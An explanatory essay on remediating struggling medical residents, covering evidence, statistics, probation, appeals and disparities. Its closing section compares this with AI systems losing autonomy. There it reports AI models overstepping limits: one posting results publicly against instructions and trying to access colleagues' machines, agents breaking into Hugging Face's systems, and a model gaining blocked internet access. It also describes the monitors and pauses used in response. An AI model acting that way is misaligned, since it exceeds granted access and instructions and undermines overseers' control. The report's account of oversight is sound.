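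Training could still be useful. Almost 63% of the directors said that fewer than a quarter of their core faculty had any specific training in remediation, and only five programs had trained everyone. With so few well-trained programs to compare, the survey could easily miss a moderate benefit. *The dos, don’ts and don’t knows of remediation in medical education*, a set of guidelines, tentatively recommends training for frontline teachers. It also suggests that more experienced faculty probably remediate more effectively, and a count of workshops attended wouldn't measure that experience.

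Some of the predictors that did emerge are artifacts. Family medicine programs with fewer residents in remediation were more likely to succeed with all of them (P < .001). But if every resident at every program had an 85% chance of success, a program with one resident in remediation would have an 85% chance of a perfect record, while a program with five would have only a 44% chance (0.85^5). The family medicine researchers also ran many comparisons and warn that some of their significant results probably arose by chance.

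### Faculty hours and probation

Guerrasio and colleagues found that each hour of face-to-face faculty time was associated with 3.1% lower odds of probation. If the faculty time caused this reduction, ten hours would lower the odds by about 27% (0.969^10 ≈ 0.73), so a learner with a 20% chance of probation would have about a 15% chance.

The abstract's confidence interval for this figure, 0.09 to 0.63, can't be right, because the odds ratio of 0.969 lies outside it. Reading the interval as percentage reductions doesn't help, because 3.1 lies outside it too. It may belong to another comparison or contain a typing error. The figure for all bad outcomes together, 2.6% lower odds per hour, is safer to use because its interval, 0.96 to 0.99, contains the estimate. Over ten hours, that interval corresponds to odds between 10% and 34% lower.

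The association is therefore probably real, but the hours themselves may not prevent probation. Learners with reasoning or mental health problems received significantly more faculty time than others, and the learners who ended up on probation were those with professionalism problems. The invented figures below show how this could produce the Colorado result even if faculty time had no effect. In them, learners with professionalism problems have a 30% chance of probation and everyone else has a 10% chance, however many hours they get.

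| | 10 hours of faculty time | 20 hours of faculty time |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism problem | 12 of 40 on probation | 6 of 20 on probation |
| Other problems | 4 of 40 on probation | 5 of 50 on probation |
| Everyone | 16 of 80 (20%) | 11 of 70 (16%) |

In the bottom row, ten more hours go with about 25% lower odds of probation, close to the 27% calculated from the Colorado figure. Adjusting for the type of deficit would remove this distortion, but others would remain. Learners who resign or go on probation in the second week have had little time to build up hours. Learners who turn up, do the exercises and ask for another session get more hours, and they would probably have done better anyway.

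The estimate could also be too low. If faculty give extra time to the people they are most worried about, as they probably did with Colorado's reasoning learners, the hours look less useful than they are. A fairer comparison would use differences in hours that have nothing to do with the learner, such as those that arise when the remediation specialist is on leave for a semester.

### Improving without any help

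Programs remediate residents who have recently done badly. Some of these residents would do better next time without help, because a bad result is usually partly bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose that a program gives all its residents a test with an average score of 100 and a retest reliability of 0.7. This means that if the residents took the test twice without changing in between, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.7. The rest of the variation comes from things like which cases came up and how well each resident had slept. The program picks out the residents who scored 80. Their expected score on a second test is the average plus 0.7 times their distance from it:

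100 + 0.7 × (80 − 100) = 86

The group gains six points with no help. If the program had coached them in between, it would probably have attributed the gain to the coaching.

The effect on a success rate can be much larger. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that a resident needs 85 to meet the standard. The share of the residents who scored 80 and then pass a second test, again with no help, depends on how reliable the test is:

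| Retest reliability | Expected second score | Share who pass with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 86 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 82 | 25% |

If the assessment had a reliability of 0.7, the program could report a 56% success rate for a plan that had no effect. If it gave those who failed one more try, about 74% would pass one of the two attempts.

One attending's impression after a few weeks on a ward is probably less reliable than the judgment of a committee that has heard from six supervisors independently. A program that refers residents for remediation after one bad rotation will therefore see more of them recover on their own, and it will look more successful than a program that waits for several concerns. Residents also improve through ordinary training. By spring, a resident will have admitted many more patients than she had in the autumn, although the program will also expect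 more of her.

Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation for the Colorado result, in which 96% of learners remediated for reasoning passed reassessment. A specialist had fully assessed them first, so probably few were there because of one bad day, and the people who reassessed them didn't know that they had been in remediation. For these reasons, it is the strongest result in favor of remediation. But the pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 53 learners would have passed the same assessments at the start, and assessors sometimes pass clearly unsatisfactory trainees whom they have never met.

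### What graduation leaves out

Graduation rates may reveal little about whether remediation works. In Reamy and Harman's records, 209 of the 230 residents who entered the program graduated, or 91%. About 21 had been in trouble, for reasons ranging from insufficient knowledge to substance abuse and divorce, and 90% of those graduated. So residents in trouble graduated at about the same rate as everyone else, though a few of the others may still have been in training when the study ended. Either the program successfully remediated nearly all of its struggling residents, or graduation did little to test whether they had improved.

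Remediation can also be so common that needing it is a poor guide to a resident's prospects. MDedge's *Remediation, Attrition Rates High in Surgery Residents* describes a study of six academic surgery programs in California, where almost a third of residents needed remediation over 11 years. Most of them completed the program. Only the third-year in-training exam score predicted which residents would leave.

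The director who ran a resident's remediation usually also decides whether that resident graduates. Directors sometimes graduate residents despite doubts about them, as almost a quarter of those in Wilson and colleagues' survey had done. Any such resident who had been through remediation would count as a success, so a program could reach a 100% success rate by never failing anyone.

Measuring success by graduation can also make a good decision look like a failure. If a resident is still dangerous after a year of careful coaching, dismissing them protects patients but lowers the program's success rate. Some residents who leave may have changed programs or careers for reasons unrelated to their competence. McMaster dismissed only three of the 13 residents who didn't complete their programs. The files don't show what happened to most of the others.

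Of the 100 Toronto residents, 47 needed more than one period of remediation. The board extended remediation immediately for 32 of them. The other 15 returned to ordinary training and later came back to the board. If follow-up had ended with the first remediation, those 15 would have been counted as successes. Some of them may have developed a new problem, for example when they first had to run a team, but a relapse would be worrying because they were probably working with less supervision by then.

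There is almost no evidence on whether remediated residents go on to treat patients safely. The Toronto researchers came closest to measuring this by looking up medical licenses. Of the 78 residents who finished, 49 had an independent license in Ontario, one was registered there as a resident, and two were registered in other provinces. Another 20 were international trainees who had probably gone home, and the researchers couldn't trace the remaining six. A license shows that a doctor has met the formal requirements, but a doctor can easily keep one while making occasional serious errors, such as missing one lung clot a year.

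It is difficult to judge remediation by patient outcomes, even when they are available. During residency, good supervision can hide an unsafe resident. After residency, serious harm is rare, and its causes usually include other staff and the patient's illness. Discipline by a licensing board is easier to count, but only about 1% of the internists Papadakis and colleagues followed were disciplined.

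### A trial that would settle it

A trial that gave some struggling residents no help would be hard to defend, given ACGME's rules and the risk to patients. But a trial could give everyone the same closer supervision and vary only the coaching.

1. Several programs agree on what counts as a deficit, for instance a reasoning problem that a specialist has confirmed from more than one source.
2. Assessors who don't know the residents test each of them on 20 cases.
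3. Half of the residents, chosen at random, start coaching at once. The other half start eight weeks later.
4. At eight weeks, before the second group starts, the same kind of assessors test everyone again on new cases.

The residents waiting for coaching would show how much people improve through luck, ordinary training and closer supervision. Any extra improvement in the first group would be the effect of the coaching. An eight-week wait should be long enough, since Colorado's reasoning plan took about four to six weeks. It is also not much longer than many programs already take to find the cause of a resident's difficulties and write a plan.

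This design can't show whether the benefit lasts, because everyone gets coaching after eight weeks. To find out, the trial could randomly assign residents to two methods, such as Colorado's ten steps and Virginia's focus on one skill, and test them again a year later. It should keep residents who resign or are dismissed in their original groups when comparing results. Otherwise, a method so unpleasant that the weakest residents quit would seem to work better.

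The biggest obstacle is recruiting enough residents. If 80% of residents passed with one method and 90% with the other, a trial would need about 200 residents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Virginia coached 38 trainees for reasoning problems in five years, so it would need more than 50 years to recruit enough on its own. Measuring how many cases each resident handles well, instead of whether they pass, would greatly reduce the number needed. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 residents per group, which ten programs like Virginia's could recruit in under two years if everyone agreed to take part. A trial measuring later disciplinary action isn't feasible, because detecting even a doubling of risk from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 doctors in each group.

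Not everyone would agree to take part. Residents who already feel ashamed may not want their results in a study, and in a department with 12 residents, colleagues could easily work out who is in it. Other residents may feel unable to refuse when the request comes from a director who will decide their future, so someone outside the program would have to ask them. Hospitals may worry that a dismissed resident will argue in an appeal that random assignment gave them the worse plan. A hospital could reasonably answer that nobody knows yet which plan is worse, but its lawyers may not want to rely on that.

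A trial across several programs would also require them to deliver the same treatment. *Post graduate remediation programs in medicine* (Cheong, Quah and colleagues, 2022), a review of 101 articles, describes how differences between doctors, programs and health systems hinder a consistent approach. A trial of "remediation" in general would mix coaching, extra reading and repeated rotations, and a director could not tell from the average result which of them to use.

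Some effects of remediation can be estimated without a randomized trial. If a program sends every resident below a fixed in-training exam score to remediation, the residents just below the cutoff will be very similar to those just above it. Comparing the two groups' scores a year later would give a fair estimate of the effect of remediation. This method works for medical knowledge, which emergency medicine directors already remediate with fairly few failures. Professionalism has no comparable score, so a group of residencies could introduce a new coaching scheme one at a time, in random order, and compare the residencies that have it with those still waiting.

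## Deciding on return, probation or dismissal, and hearing appeals

Nobody has run such a trial, so when a remediation plan ends, the program has to decide on weaker evidence. Dr. Moran's plan ends on 28 February, and the competency committee then has to recommend what happens to her. Lefebvre, Williamson and colleagues, a group of four doctors and three lawyers, list three duties of program leaders during remediation in *Legal Considerations in the Remediation and Dismissal of Graduate Medical Trainees*: helping the resident learn, keeping patients safe and maintaining the standards of the specialty. These duties can conflict when the plan ends, because another three months of teaching may help the resident but leave the program with a doctor it can't yet trust.

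### How much the result shows

Dr. Moran had to show the target behavior in at least 16 of 20 cases. Suppose again that she is either a resident who shows it in 60% of cases or one who shows it in 90%, and that in early February the committee thinks the two equally likely. Each additional case out of the 20 that she handles well instead of badly then multiplies the odds that she is the stronger resident by six.

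| Cases handled well out of 20 | Chance that she is the stronger resident |
|---|---|
| 17 | 94% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 15 | 30% |
| 14 | 7% |
| 12 | 0.2% |

Her score of 17 is good evidence for returning her to ordinary training. A score of 16 would also pass, but it would leave more than a one in four chance that the problem remains, so the program should probably watch a few of her admissions over the following months. Some follow-up makes sense after any pass, since 15 of Toronto's 100 residents resumed ordinary training and later returned to the board of examiners.

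A score of 15 is a good reason to extend, because an extension brings new information. There is nearly a one in three chance that she is fine, and if she then scored 17 on 20 new cases, that chance would rise to about 87%. Extending after a score of 12 would make sense only if the program could offer a different kind of teaching, because more testing is very unlikely to change the answer. Indiana University School of Medicine's *Performance Concerns* requires a program that extends training because of slow academic progress to have a formal plan in place and notify the official in charge of all residencies, which should discourage aimless extensions.

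Probation suits a resident who has clearly missed a standard they had a fair chance of meeting, or whose deficits are too serious for an ordinary plan. Non-renewal suits a resident who is safe under supervision but won't reach the next year's standard, and it gives them some months to find another career. Immediate dismissal is easiest to justify when supervision can't make the resident safe, as with someone who invents examination findings.

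The evidence is not strong enough to justify dismissing a resident because of what they may do after training. In *Reading the Writing on the Wall*, Beason, Roberts and colleagues (2026) reviewed the files of 119 residents who entered one orthopaedic surgery program between 1978 and 2013, and found recorded performance problems for 42 of them. A third of these 42 failed the first part of the specialty's board examination on their first attempt, compared with 8% of the other 77. The 42 were also more likely to have at least two signs of later trouble, such as board failure or very poor patient reviews (31% versus 6%).

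The best cutoff for predicting failure on the first part was four or more recorded problems, which identified 68% of the residents who failed and wrongly flagged 15% of those who passed. Because far more residents passed than failed, about half of the flagged residents had passed. The link between recorded problems and later trouble may also be partly circular, because adverse outcomes included failure to finish residency, and the program itself had dismissed five of the residents. Beason and colleagues conclude that the count isn't enough to decide what to do with a resident, but that it justifies a serious talk about remediation and whether orthopaedics suits them.

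### Who should decide

In the United States, the program director has the final say, but institutions involve people from outside the program in the most serious decisions. Indiana's program directors must consult the department chair, the division head and the official in charge of all residencies before ending a resident's appointment. In Canada, the program's own committee has more power. Under Western University's *PGME Resident Probation Checklist* (2024), the residency program committee decides on probation or delegates the decision to its competence committee.

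A program director may be biased by having supported the resident for a year, having been embarrassed by them, or needing someone to cover night shifts, so it seems sensible for the panel to include at least one senior doctor from another program who has no stake in the outcome. Supervisors who recorded the concerns should give evidence but shouldn't vote on whether it is convincing. The coach should stay out of the decision for the same reasons that apply to reassessment.

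The resident should also have a chance to speak before the committee decides, because it is much easier to change a committee's mind before it has announced a decision. The template letter in Augusta University's *Notice of Probation* (2024) tells residents they may ask to speak to the committee directly, but the letter goes out after the committee has reviewed the case.

### Probation from one institution to another

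Probation means different things at different institutions. Rutgers Health (2026) defines it as a disciplinary period that starts when a resident hasn't made the expected progress during an earlier "period of concern", or immediately if the deficiencies are severe. At Western University, probation is similar to remediation, except that the resident must improve enough to be allowed to continue.

Florida International University's *Academic underperformance* (2026) sets no fixed order for its measures, so a program can start with probation. The committee must review any measure within 12 weeks. Mayo Clinic's probation usually lasts at least three months from the day the resident is notified, according to the copy of its policy posted by the Society for Vascular Surgery (2022). That minimum is a few days longer than Florida's limit. Neither limit rests on evidence about how long residents need.

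The Florida policy also sets out what each measure means for the resident:

| Measure | Resident keeps seeing patients | Resident can appeal | Reportable to the medical board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance improvement plan | Yes | No | No |
| Probation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-promotion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-renewal or dismissal | No | Yes | Yes |

Probation differs from the other measures because it can leave a resident with a record that they cannot contest and that a medical board may see for years. The University of Toledo (1997) lets residents appeal probation as well as the more serious measures. Appeals take time, so a program that wants to act quickly has some reason to avoid them. But if probation is meant to be a period of help that needs no appeal, it would be more consistent not to report it.

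### Whether probation helps

Guerrasio, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Characteristics, Deficits, and Outcomes of Residents Placed on Probation*, studied the residents whom the University of Colorado put on probation between 2002 and 2012. Men were over-represented among them, according to *Unprofessional behaviour of GP residents leading to a dismissal dispute*, which cites the study. Four Colorado learners with reasoning deficits graduated after probation, but the numbers are too small to give a success rate.

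Even a reliable success rate would not show whether probation helps, because, as with remediation, the rate would depend on which residents the program chose. A program that uses probation only after a remediation plan fails will have weaker residents on probation than a program that starts with probation.

Probation could improve a resident's chances by replacing a vague worry with a deadline and by bringing the graduate medical education office into a case that one director may have been handling alone. *Defining Uniform Processes for Remediation, Probation and Termination in Residency Training* describes a process in which the director writes a revised remediation plan at this stage and may limit the resident's clinical work. If the first plan failed because it was too vague, the revision may help.

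Probation also gives residents new reasons to hide mistakes, and they may lose study time to meetings with a lawyer. Supervisors who know that a resident is on probation may notice errors they would overlook in someone else. The most plausible guess, which nobody has tested, is that probation helps residents who had not understood how serious the problem was and does little for those who understood it but could not improve.

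Some programs allow at most six months of formal remediation and then move the resident to probation if the deficits remain. A group of programs could test the effect of such a limit by introducing it one program at a time, in random order, and comparing residents who had been struggling for the same number of months. The comparison should use independent assessments rather than graduation, as with the trial of coaching.

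Most residents who leave do so for reasons other than failed remediation. Yaghoubian, Galante and colleagues (2012), in *General Surgery Resident Remediation and Attrition*, followed 348 surgery residents at six programs on the West Coast of the United States. Of these, 55 left, but only two because remediation had failed. About one in five remediated residents left, compared with roughly one in seven of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some residents recorded as leaving voluntarily may have done so after a hint that they would be dismissed.

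### Notice, appeals and the US courts

Garvey points out that ACGME requires due process when a resident is dismissed for misconduct as well as for poor performance. ACGME leaves most of the details to institutions, which generally give the resident written reasons and a way to challenge the decision.

The University of Missouri's letter of warning, described in its *GME 01 Academic Deficiency Policy*, is a good example of adequate notice. It states the problems, the improvement expected and the time allowed. It also states that the faculty will review the resident's performance at the end of that time, and what may happen if it hasn't improved. If the resident refuses to sign, the program notes the refusal on the letter and the process continues. Florida International University does the same when a resident doesn't acknowledge a notice.

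People who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. In Florida, the program director discusses every measure except an improvement plan with the official in charge of residencies before telling the resident. The institution's graduate medical education committee then hears any appeal. ACGME requires that official to sit on such committees, so the official would need to step aside for the appeal to be fair.

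Residents at public institutions can also argue that a dismissal violated the Constitution, which forbids the state to take away certain interests without due process. The two leading Supreme Court cases concern students. Charlotte Horowitz was a medical student at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, where faculty criticized her clinical work, attendance and personal hygiene. The school warned her and let her start her final year on probation. When it decided that she wouldn't graduate on time, it let her appeal by being examined by seven practicing physicians. Two thought she should graduate on schedule, two wanted the school to drop her immediately, and three wanted her to stay on probation. After more poor reports, the school dismissed her without a hearing.

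In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court decided for the school. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protected the student's place, and held that she had received at least as much process as the Constitution required. The school had told her that the faculty was dissatisfied and that her graduation was in danger, and had made its decision carefully and deliberately. The school did not have to hold a formal hearing. The Court distinguished a dismissal on academic grounds from suspending a pupil for misconduct, where even an informal hearing can help establish what happened.

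Scott Ewing's case was about the decision itself rather than the procedure. The University of Michigan dismissed him from a six-year program combining undergraduate and medical studies after he failed a national examination with the lowest score in the program's history. It refused to let him retake the examination, though it had routinely let other medical students who failed try again. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Court again assumed that he had a protected interest and ruled against him, because the faculty had considered his whole record conscientiously. Judges may overturn an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted academic norms that the people responsible did not actually exercise professional judgment.

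Courts defer in this way partly because judges are in a poor position to repeat an academic judgment. A judge can hear witnesses to decide whether a student hit someone, but several teachers take months to judge whether a student reasons well enough to be a doctor. In *Horowitz* the Court also worried that formal hearings would turn teachers and students into opponents. It treated hygiene and punctuality as part of the academic judgment, which matters for residency because the deficit there is so often professionalism.

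Residents differ somewhat from students because they are also employees and care for patients, but lower courts have often treated their dismissal for poor clinical performance as academic. Private hospitals are mostly not bound by the constitutional rule, so a resident there has to rely on the contract, the hospital's own policies and employment law. Deference doesn't excuse discrimination at a public or private institution. A resident has a much better case when the program ignored its own written procedure than when its judgment was merely debatable.

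Programs usually win under this rule, so the Ottawa supervisors who dreaded appeals had less to fear from the outcome than from the process. Even when the program wins, a doctor has spent time preparing for five levels of appeal.

### The Dutch disputes

Dutch residents who challenge a dismissal first go to mediation, and can then take the dispute to a national conciliation board of the Royal Dutch Medical Association. The board has a legal chair and clerk, plus a program director and a resident who come from other institutions and preferably from the same specialty. Like the US Supreme Court, it judges whether the program decided carefully, not whether the resident is fit for the specialty. Its decision binds both sides, though residents may still go to court, and few do.

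Godschalx-Dekker and van Mook compared 35 appeals from general practice and nursing home medicine with 35 from hospital specialties, all decided between 2011 and 2020. They call the first group community-based practice. The board confirmed 29 dismissals in community practice (83%) and 21 in the hospital specialties (60%), a difference unlikely to be chance alone (p = 0.034). The residents were similar in how far they had got in training and in how many competencies they lacked. The programs had handled them differently:

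| Feature of the case | Community practice (35) | Hospital specialties (35) |
|---|---|---|
| An outside mediator took part | 29 | 2 |
| Program lacked documentation of how serious the deficits were | 1 | 8 |
| Program gave the resident too little guidance | 3 | 9 |
| Resident claimed that the workplace was unsafe for learning | 1 | 9 |
| Program dismissed the resident too early | 11 | 10 |

Community programs held quarterly progress meetings and wrote down what was wrong. They could also dismiss a resident at any time, whereas hospital programs normally had to wait for a scheduled assessment. Godschalx-Dekker and van Mook think these policies explain the result, and better records very probably helped. But mediation may have settled the disputes in which a community program had a weak case, leaving mostly strong ones for the board. The study can't separate these explanations because it includes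 only disputes the board decided.

Of the 70 dismissals, 15 rested partly on what Dutch rules call compelling reasons, such as danger to patients or fraud. The board accepted the reason in 12 of these cases. Accepted reasons included forging a record of conference attendance and failing to turn up for an emergency shift. The board rejected the reason when the program had not shown the danger, when staff had only a general feeling that the resident was unsafe, or when the program dismissed the resident long after the incident, which makes a claim of danger hard to believe.

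The 24 general practice residents are a subset of the community group. Of these, 20 (83%) had taken part in some form of remediation, such as coaching, repeated rotations, language courses or part-time work. The others included residents on long sick leave and one who had committed serious fraud, and some programs thought further help would be pointless. Problems first appeared after one year of training on average, and dismissal came after about two. The board upheld 84% of the dismissals.

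Prior remediation probably helped programs win, since it is hard for a program to show that it carefully judged a resident's capacity to improve if it never gave them the chance. It is less clear how good the remediation was. Godschalx-Dekker and van Mook found no case in which the program reported a structured analysis of why the resident was failing, or mentioned teaching time management to a disorganized resident. A board that reviews only procedure may uphold a dismissal even if the resident spent a year getting the wrong kind of help.

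A resident who wins an appeal isn't necessarily a good doctor, either. The board may order the program to let the resident continue, for instance under closer supervision with extra assessments, and occasionally at another institution. This protects patients while a new group of supervisors assesses the resident, an option the board wouldn't have if it could only choose between dismissal and reinstatement.

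In both groups, well over a third of the residents had been on sick leave, compared with 14% in an earlier study of general practice residents at a single Dutch institution. Illness may have caused the poor performance, or months of remediation and dispute may have made the residents ill. The board accepted prolonged sick leave as a ground for dismissal when it prevented remediation. A US program that dismissed a resident on this ground could face a disability discrimination claim.

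### Unequal dismissal

Black residents in the United States appear to be dismissed much more often than other residents. An unpublished ACGME analysis, reported by the news site STAT and relayed by the Advisory Board (2022), found that Black residents made up about 5% of all residents but almost 20% of those dismissed in 2015. By those shares, a Black resident was nearly five times as likely to be dismissed as any other resident. With an overall dismissal rate of 0.2% a year, this would mean roughly 0.8% of Black residents and 0.17% of everyone else. The analysis covers only one year, and readers can't check its method because it is unpublished.

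The best published numbers on attrition are for surgery. Haruno and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Sex Disparities in Resident Attrition Among Surgical Subspecialties*, analyzed records of 112,205 residents from 2001 to 2018, as Physician's Weekly reports. Of these residents, 6.9% left their programs. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that residents from groups under-represented in medicine had 1.4 times the risk of leaving for any reason and 1.92 times the risk of "unintended" attrition, compared with other residents. Women had 1.16 and 1.17 times the risk of men, respectively.

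*Importance of Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in the Hepatopancreatobiliary Workforce* reports that 10.6% of Black residents left their programs, compared with 6.2% of White residents. The rates of unintended attrition were 5.2% for Black residents and 1.8% for White residents. "Unintended" covers every withdrawal, dismissal and transfer except those for a change of career, so it includes residents who move to be near a sick parent. The figures therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from dismissal.

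The problem appears smaller or absent in emergency medicine. *A Nationwide Survey of Program Directors on Resident Attrition in Emergency Medicine* found that 81% of 52 residents who left were not from under-represented groups, about the same share as in the specialty overall. With only 52 people, the survey could have missed a fairly large difference. In pediatrics, dismissal rates fell between 2007 and 2020, but *Decline in attrition rates in United States pediatric residency and fellowship programs* mentions unpublished data suggesting that under-represented residents still make up a disproportionate share of dismissals.

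Women seem to leave residency somewhat more often than men in some specialties, while men seem to reach probation or a contested dismissal more often. According to *Why Residents Quit*, women made up 38.8% of emergency medicine residents but 44.3% of those who left between 2006 and 2016. In general surgery in 2007–2008, women and men left at almost the same rate (2.1% and 1.9%). In the Dutch disputes, men made up half of the dismissed general practice residents who appealed but only about 24% of residents in that specialty. Men were therefore roughly three times as likely as women to come before the board, though they may also be more inclined to appeal. The Dutch hospital specialties showed no clear difference.

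Biased assessment could explain much of the racial gap. Boatright and colleagues examined the ratings of 9,026 internal medicine residents who graduated in 2016 and 2017, and found differences that they think reflect racial and ethnic bias, according to Psychiatric News (2022). They found no significant differences among residents who trained at historically Black institutions, PsychiatryOnline reports, which is hard to explain if the ratings measure only ability. But there are few such programs, so the study could have missed a real difference, and the programs may teach and support these residents better.

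Another explanation is that training itself goes worse for some residents. In a 2020 survey of 7,000 residents that the Advisory Board cites, almost a quarter reported discrimination because of race, ethnicity or religion. Black residents reported it most, and residents who reported it were more likely to be burned out. A resident who gets less teaching and fewer second chances may perform worse, and an accurate assessment would then record the effect of unfair treatment. Some people also suspect that applicant selection or unequal schooling before residency contributes. Separating these explanations would require comparing residents who performed equally well on blind assessments, and none of the studies on dismissal does this.

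Small differences can also compound from one stage to the next. Suppose that Black residents are 1.5 times as likely as others to have a concern recorded, then 1.5 times as likely to go from a concern to remediation, from remediation to probation, and from probation to dismissal. Overall, they would be about five times as likely to be dismissed (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), which is close to the ratio in the ACGME figure. No single committee would see anything remarkable in its own decisions. Real differences in performance would compound in the same way, so the calculation doesn't prove bias, but it shows why counting only dismissals isn't enough.

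Institutions could count residents by race and sex at every step and pool the counts nationally, since one program dismisses too few people for a pattern to show. They could also write the standard before remediation starts, have people who don't know the resident judge the final cases, and give residents an independent adviser. Advocates such as Black Doc Village have also campaigned publicly. Its president told Good Morning America, in *Some Black physicians say they were pushed out of hospitals*, that the group intervenes in a system that keeps pushing Black doctors out. No published trial shows that any of these measures narrows the gap. Written standards and blind assessment are still worthwhile because they make decisions more accurate for everyone.

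Bias can enter a remediation plan as well as a rating. One Dutch general practice resident had to discuss with a mentor which aspects of their cultural background might be holding back their improvement, and the published decision doesn't specify them. It is hard to see how a resident could meet that goal or how anyone could assess it. A third of the 24 residents had linguistic or cultural issues on file, and some clearly needed language teaching, but programs can define and test language skills.

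### After a dismissal

A dismissed resident needs a new program or a new career, and both depend on what the old program tells people. State licensing boards and hospitals ask programs to verify an applicant's training, and their forms commonly include questions about probation, suspension and investigations. Some programs have to report earlier. Marshall University requires its programs to promptly and confidentially notify the medical director of each affiliated hospital where its trainees work about an administrative probation, but generally not about problems that don't affect safety or quality of care.

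A resident's dismissal is generally not reportable to the National Practitioner Data Bank, because residents usually work under the training program without hospital privileges of their own. An exception is a resident who also works independently outside the program and loses privileges in that job.

ACGME rules require a program to obtain verification of a transferring resident's earlier training and a summary of the resident's performance before accepting them. The quality of that summary depends on the former director. A director who has negotiated a quiet resignation may confirm only the dates of training, because the hospital's lawyers prefer it or because the director wants to give the resident a fresh start.

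Moving to another specialty sometimes solves the problem. A resident with poor manual skills may make a very good radiologist, but one who misses dangerous diagnoses or falsifies records will probably do the same in the next specialty. In *A national study of attrition in general surgery training*, 62% of the leavers whose plans were known went to residencies outside surgery, most often anesthesiology (21%) and radiology (11%). Nearly all had resigned (about 3% of residents resigned that year, and only 0.4% had their contracts terminated), so dismissed residents may find it harder to get a place.

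Three of the 24 Dutch general practice residents had been enrolled in general practice training before. One had lied on a resumé about an earlier failed attempt, and the new program found out within the first months. A program that writes a reference that says nothing of substance also keeps the next program from learning about a failed attempt, even though nobody has lied.

The earlier example, in which six supervisors each record a concern or don't, shows what can happen when a program doesn't pass on its concerns about a resident. Suppose three of the six at the old program recorded concerns, which put the chance that the resident was struggling at 91%. The resident moves, the problem persists, and one of six supervisors at the new program records a concern. With the old file, the new committee would put the chance at about 93%. Without it, the committee will put the chance at 13% and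 reasonably do very little, and the resident will admit patients with as much freedom as anyone else in the same year of training.

Full disclosure also has drawbacks. It may keep harming a resident who fixed a problem years ago, and directors will hesitate to intervene early if every early step is reported to later programs. A good compromise might be to leave successful informal help out of the reference and to state formal decisions, the observed problems and their outcome plainly. The resident should see the statement and be able to add a reply. The statement would be most useful if it also listed the activities the resident was doing under closer supervision on leaving, so that the new program could start with the same supervision and decide for itself when to relax it.

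## How AI systems have had autonomy withdrawn so far

Companies, a hospital and a state regulator have all taken autonomy away from AI systems in recent years. Each case raises the questions a program director faces with a struggling resident: what triggered the withdrawal, who decided on it, which work it covered, what had to happen before autonomy was restored, and whether it has been. The fullest accounts come from two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, describing their own decisions. Outsiders have checked only parts of these accounts.

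### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model built to work alone on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model kept trying where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. It once published its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal channel. None of OpenAI's existing tests had shown this behavior, so there was no threshold for the model to cross. OpenAI paused access after several incidents.

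Before restoring it, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to take a look.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it published no counts. The misses included an attempt, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines, which a stricter judge might have rated as more severe. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards using its experience with the same model, which was the source of the replayed tasks. The replay is therefore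 weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work on new tasks, just as a resident's passing on cases she had been coached on would be weak evidence of her competence.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The model returned under closer supervision than before the pause, much like the intermediate stage that would suit Dr. Moran.

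### The summer pauses

OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume.

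This is the closest any developer has come to the way a residency can withdraw a trainee's permission for night admissions while letting them continue in clinic. OpenAI also brought work back in a sensible order, moving safety research to the more secure environments first because that was the work it most needed to continue.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs gave it some evidence about how the models behaved. The large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

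OpenAI had a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities that it first published in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold. The framework therefore included a withdrawal trigger, meaning an event or measured threshold fixed in advance that moves a system back to closer supervision.

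The trigger, though, was based on Astra's capabilities rather than its conduct. Residents lose autonomy for lacking a skill or misusing one, never for becoming too skilled. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of conduct, and OpenAI had to improvise its response.

In August, OpenAI also described a rule for future alarms. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is sensible because staff don't have to be sure that something is wrong before they act, whereas the Ottawa supervisors wouldn't fail a resident without firm evidence. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, an added burden like the senior doctor's extra hours at night.

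### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in a training run gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI's automatic shutoff failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Either the monitoring system had graded the alert as less than critical, or staff took five times as long as the August rule allowed for a critical alert.

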